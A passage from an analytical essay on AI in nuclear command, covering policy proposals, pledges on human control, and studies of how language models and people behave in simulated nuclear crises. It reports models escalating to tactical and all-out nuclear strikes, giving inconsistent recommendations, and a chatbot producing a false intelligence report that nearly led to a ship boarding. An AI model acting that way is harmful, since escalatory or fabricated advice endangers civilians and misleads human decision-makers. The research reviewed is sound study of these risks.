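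### From a film to expert meetings

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (February 2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, called for an international framework on AI in nuclear command. Its proposals included a ban on offensive AI capabilities, voluntary national measures and a high-level political declaration.

Later that month, the institute paid for a one-day workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the resulting report from the Federation of American Scientists, is more measured than the film. Participants thought AI posed little risk in maintenance and logistics, but more in planning, targeting and advice to decision-makers. They knew of no US guidance for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, and saw an opportunity to write some because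 much of the American system is too old to run modern AI.

The workshop also examined the main argument for AI in nuclear command, that it would give leaders more time. Some participants agreed, while others feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions. The report recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time, such as a change of doctrine or simpler technology, before adopting it. It also calls for clear rules, specific requirements for human control, talks with other nuclear powers and better training for the system's operators.

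In a paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the federation's work on global risk, gives an example of how software could influence a leader without making the decision. A green box reading "missile fueling identified" conveys much less urgency than a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Aguirre contributed a paper on automation bias. He adds that a government may assume the worst about a rival's automation, for example that its warning system could trigger a launch automatically, and react to that fear.

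The institute and the federation held a second meeting in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants also considered how AI could reduce nuclear risk, a possibility the film leaves out. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) praised AI companies for opposing the use of AI to kill without meaningful human control. Tegmark urged lawmakers to make that limit law, much as Chaudhry and Klein had asked in 2023.

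### The Nobel laureates' declaration

From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and staff of AI companies, met at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo near Rome. Over a dozen laureates signed the final declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026). The declaration states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control.

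This would not ban all AI from nuclear command, and the declaration does not define "reckless". A treaty would have to settle whether the word covers software that ranks a president's options or only software that can launch weapons. To address the nuclear policies that make the film's crisis fatal, the declaration also asks states to lower alert levels, lengthen decision time, move away from launch on warning and ultimately eliminate nuclear weapons.

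Its requests overlap with the institute's, but there is no good evidence that the institute was involved. The Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) names International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and an earlier Nobel assembly as the initiators. Mares's *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* lists only some of the co-sponsors, and the institute is not among them.

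The institute's primer says the integration of AI into nuclear systems is not inevitable, but supporters of the declaration disagree. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the board of the physicians' group, argued that AI is already entering these systems and that nobody can reverse this, so governments must abolish nuclear weapons. If she is right, limits on AI are a poor substitute for disarmament. But disarmament has been a goal for decades, and a rule on AI could take effect while the weapons still exist. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests starting with quicker steps, such as hotlines and notice of missile launches, because a treaty will take time.

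### What governments have promised

Governments have gone furthest in committing to human control over the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, four of the five major nuclear powers, the United States, Britain, France and China, have stated that humans should control nuclear weapons. Russian officials seem to hold similar views but have not joined such initiatives. In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle for the United States and China, the two countries in the film. Congress has also made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

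The war in the backstory could happen with all these promises in force, because no AI in it decides to fire a nuclear weapon. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, since states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other to it. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. Such a firebreak might have stopped the exchange of alerts at 2.28.

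When President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they appear to have reached an agreement on military AI that extends beyond nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Requiring humans to be "involved" would presumably forbid TLDR from readying missile defences without approval, but it would allow an officer to accept TLDR's advice on DEFCON 2 without question, which the institute would not consider meaningful control.

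The two leaders had already agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is closer to the hotlines that Chaudhry and Klein requested, and the commanders in the film's backstory badly need one. But those commanders fail to communicate partly because they don't trust each other, and a hotline would not create that trust.

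The institute's requests may not have led to these agreements, though they came first. The US commission that Schmidt chaired recommended a pledge on human control in 2021, before the film came out, and crisis hotlines date from the Cold War.

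## Does the evidence show that AI makes escalation more likely?

Researchers have run experiments on both AI models and people, mostly separately. Some experiments ask large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to lead or advise a country in an imaginary crisis. Others measure how readily people accept a computer's advice.

### Language models in imaginary crises

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run fictional countries. All five escalated, in rare cases to nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and that better reasoning did not prevent it.

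For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each model led a nuclear-armed country against a rival, with both sides moving at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

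In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for the battlefield. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, which Gemini chose in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step (a final nuclear warning in one game, a wider nuclear campaign in the other), and a random accident in the simulation turned it into all-out war. Payne included such accidents to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that the accidents could only escalate the conflict, and could happen only once play had reached nuclear levels.

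Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a time limit. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This fits the advocates' worry about time pressure, but Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also threatened the government's survival. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

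Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Payne's experiment comes closest of all these to the feedback loop that the Future of Life Institute calls artificial escalation, because two AI systems were reacting to each other.

### Why another study found far less nuclear use

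Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions many more times in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 responses from eight models. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

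The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers about escalation, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use in at most 1.9 percent. These figures are not directly comparable to Payne's 95 percent, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted every game that included at least one tactical strike.

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 decisions across both sides. If, for illustration, each decision independently had a 1.9 percent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be 1 − 0.981³², or about 46 percent. A model that looks restrained in one answer could therefore be dangerous over a long crisis.

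The calculation explains only part of the gap. Even with the highest rate of any model in the benchmark, it gives less than half of Payne's figure. Decisions in a crisis also aren't independent, since one side's strike makes the other's more likely. And unlike a single policy question, Payne's games had winners and losers, which gave the models a reason to take risks.

### The same model, almost never or almost always

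A third study shows how much the set-up matters. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a board game between two countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected to win and left out civilians and ethics. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

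| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country, one question at a time | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis game with a winner | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game, with no retaliation possible | 93–100% of answers, depending on language and scenario |

These figures show that a good result on one test is weak evidence of safety in another setting, but they do not measure how often the model would recommend a strike in a real command centre.

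Touchent's main finding is that some models launched less often in Japanese than in English. When the model's side was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 53 to 13 percent. The language of the model's reasoning seemed to matter more than the language of the question. In a separate test with an English prompt, Claude launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries stronger associations with their victims, which is plausible but hard to check without the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

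Users may be able to reduce escalation by changing a model's settings or instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. The average escalation score fell by 48 percent when they lowered the setting that controls the randomness of the model's answers. Telling the model to write private notes on de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

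Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless use accounts for some of the alarming behaviour in earlier experiments. But they tested one small model, and their scoring did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Instructions can also make models more escalatory. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, as a real crisis briefing might well do. With those sentences added, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, one of them by 8 percentage points.

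The country being advised had a larger effect. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

Inconsistency may be a more practical problem than aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might have produced a different one.

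To tell whether AI makes escalation *more* likely, researchers also need to know what people would do in its place. Neither Payne's tournament nor the benchmark included human players. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues that had no nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That is some evidence for the advocates' side, but it dates from 2024, and developers have released newer models since all of these experiments, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

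### Do people follow bad advice?

An aggressive recommendation is dangerous only if someone acts on it. The Future of Life Institute argues that people under stress tend to defer to machines, and experiments on automation bias test part of that claim.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice too readily, appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. If leaders follow the same pattern, those who have been impressed by AI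 but have not yet learned its limits would be the most likely to rely on it too much.

Soldiers may be better than the public at judging when to trust an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. This counts against the idea that anyone who works with a military AI will obey it, and it suggests that training can help, though the researchers say they can't prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were also volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, without the pressure of a real crisis.

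Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences, and concluded that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Better software may make the problem worse. The West Point paper cites research showing that people make more such errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This matters for nuclear warning because a system might perform well for years before its first serious mistake.

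People can also cause deaths by trusting a computer too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials called off the operation after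 they found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of war. The account relies on four anonymous sources. If it is accurate, it is an example of a danger the advocates describe, because false information set a military operation in motion even though the software had no authority over any weapon. But people caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. A ship moves slowly enough for officials to check a report, while a missile warning would leave them only minutes. Human analysts also make serious mistakes without AI, so a single case can't show that the software made such errors more common.

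### Accurate information can also lead to bad decisions

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that some danger would remain even without false reports. They are concerned with psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 Americans considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. When told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent of participants preferred it to continuing the ground war. When told it would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent did, only 4 percentage points fewer.

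Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. This result is the most relevant to decision-support software, because a program that added an extreme option to a leader's list could make a lesser nuclear strike more attractive, even if all the information it displayed was accurate.

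Slovic and Lin argue that AI would add to these weaknesses by producing more information than people can absorb, and too quickly. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads hostile preparations into the movement. Their prediction is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment involved no AI, and the participants were members of the public. Human staff also write lists of options, and a well-designed program could make the deaths from each option harder to ignore.

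### How AI could make war less likely

The best argument for using AI in nuclear warning is that it could catch errors and give leaders more time. Better detection would help, but less than its accuracy figures suggest, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that during a tense period there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way when a warning system makes an assessment. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is none. An alarm then has only about a 9 percent chance of being real. If AI cut the rate of false alarms to 0.1 percent, that chance would rise to about 50 percent. About half of the alarms would still be false, and officers would have more reason to believe them.

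Engineers also cannot be sure that an error rate measured in peacetime would hold in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions.

Armed forces might also use the time they save to act faster. Kahn and colleagues note that in the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used an AI system called Maven to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Those commanders were attacking and wanted speed, but a president facing a possible false alarm would have good reason to spend the extra minutes checking it, particularly if the country's nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate.

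Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see both opportunities and risks in adding AI to nuclear command. They report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including protecting command systems (NC3) from cyberattack. AI Frontiers more confidently predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon.

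Slow adoption in nuclear forces is reassuring about the most direct route to disaster, but less so about indirect ones, because software used in planning and intelligence analysis could shape a leader's view of a crisis. The report about the Chinese ship came from ordinary intelligence work, outside nuclear command.

In the TNSR interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz expects trust in military AI to change as the technology matures, and suggests that the optimists and the pessimists may both be right at different times. If so, whether AI raises or lowers the risk will depend partly on when a crisis happens.

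### What nobody has tested

No public study has observed commanders using current AI systems in a real crisis. Experiments with language models leave out the people who would receive the advice, and experiments on automation bias use simple tasks with nothing at stake. Language models also don't represent all military AI. A program that classifies missile launches from satellite data works very differently from a chatbot, and governments keep most information about such programs secret.

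Researchers could learn more without waiting for a crisis by running war games with experienced officers and former officials. They could give AI advice to half of the teams at random and plant errors in some of it. Comparing the teams would show whether the advice changed how far they escalated, and the planted errors would show how often teams caught bad advice. Games with AI on both sides could also test whether a feedback loop forms when people have to approve each step. The games would still differ from a real crisis because the players would know that no one was going to die.
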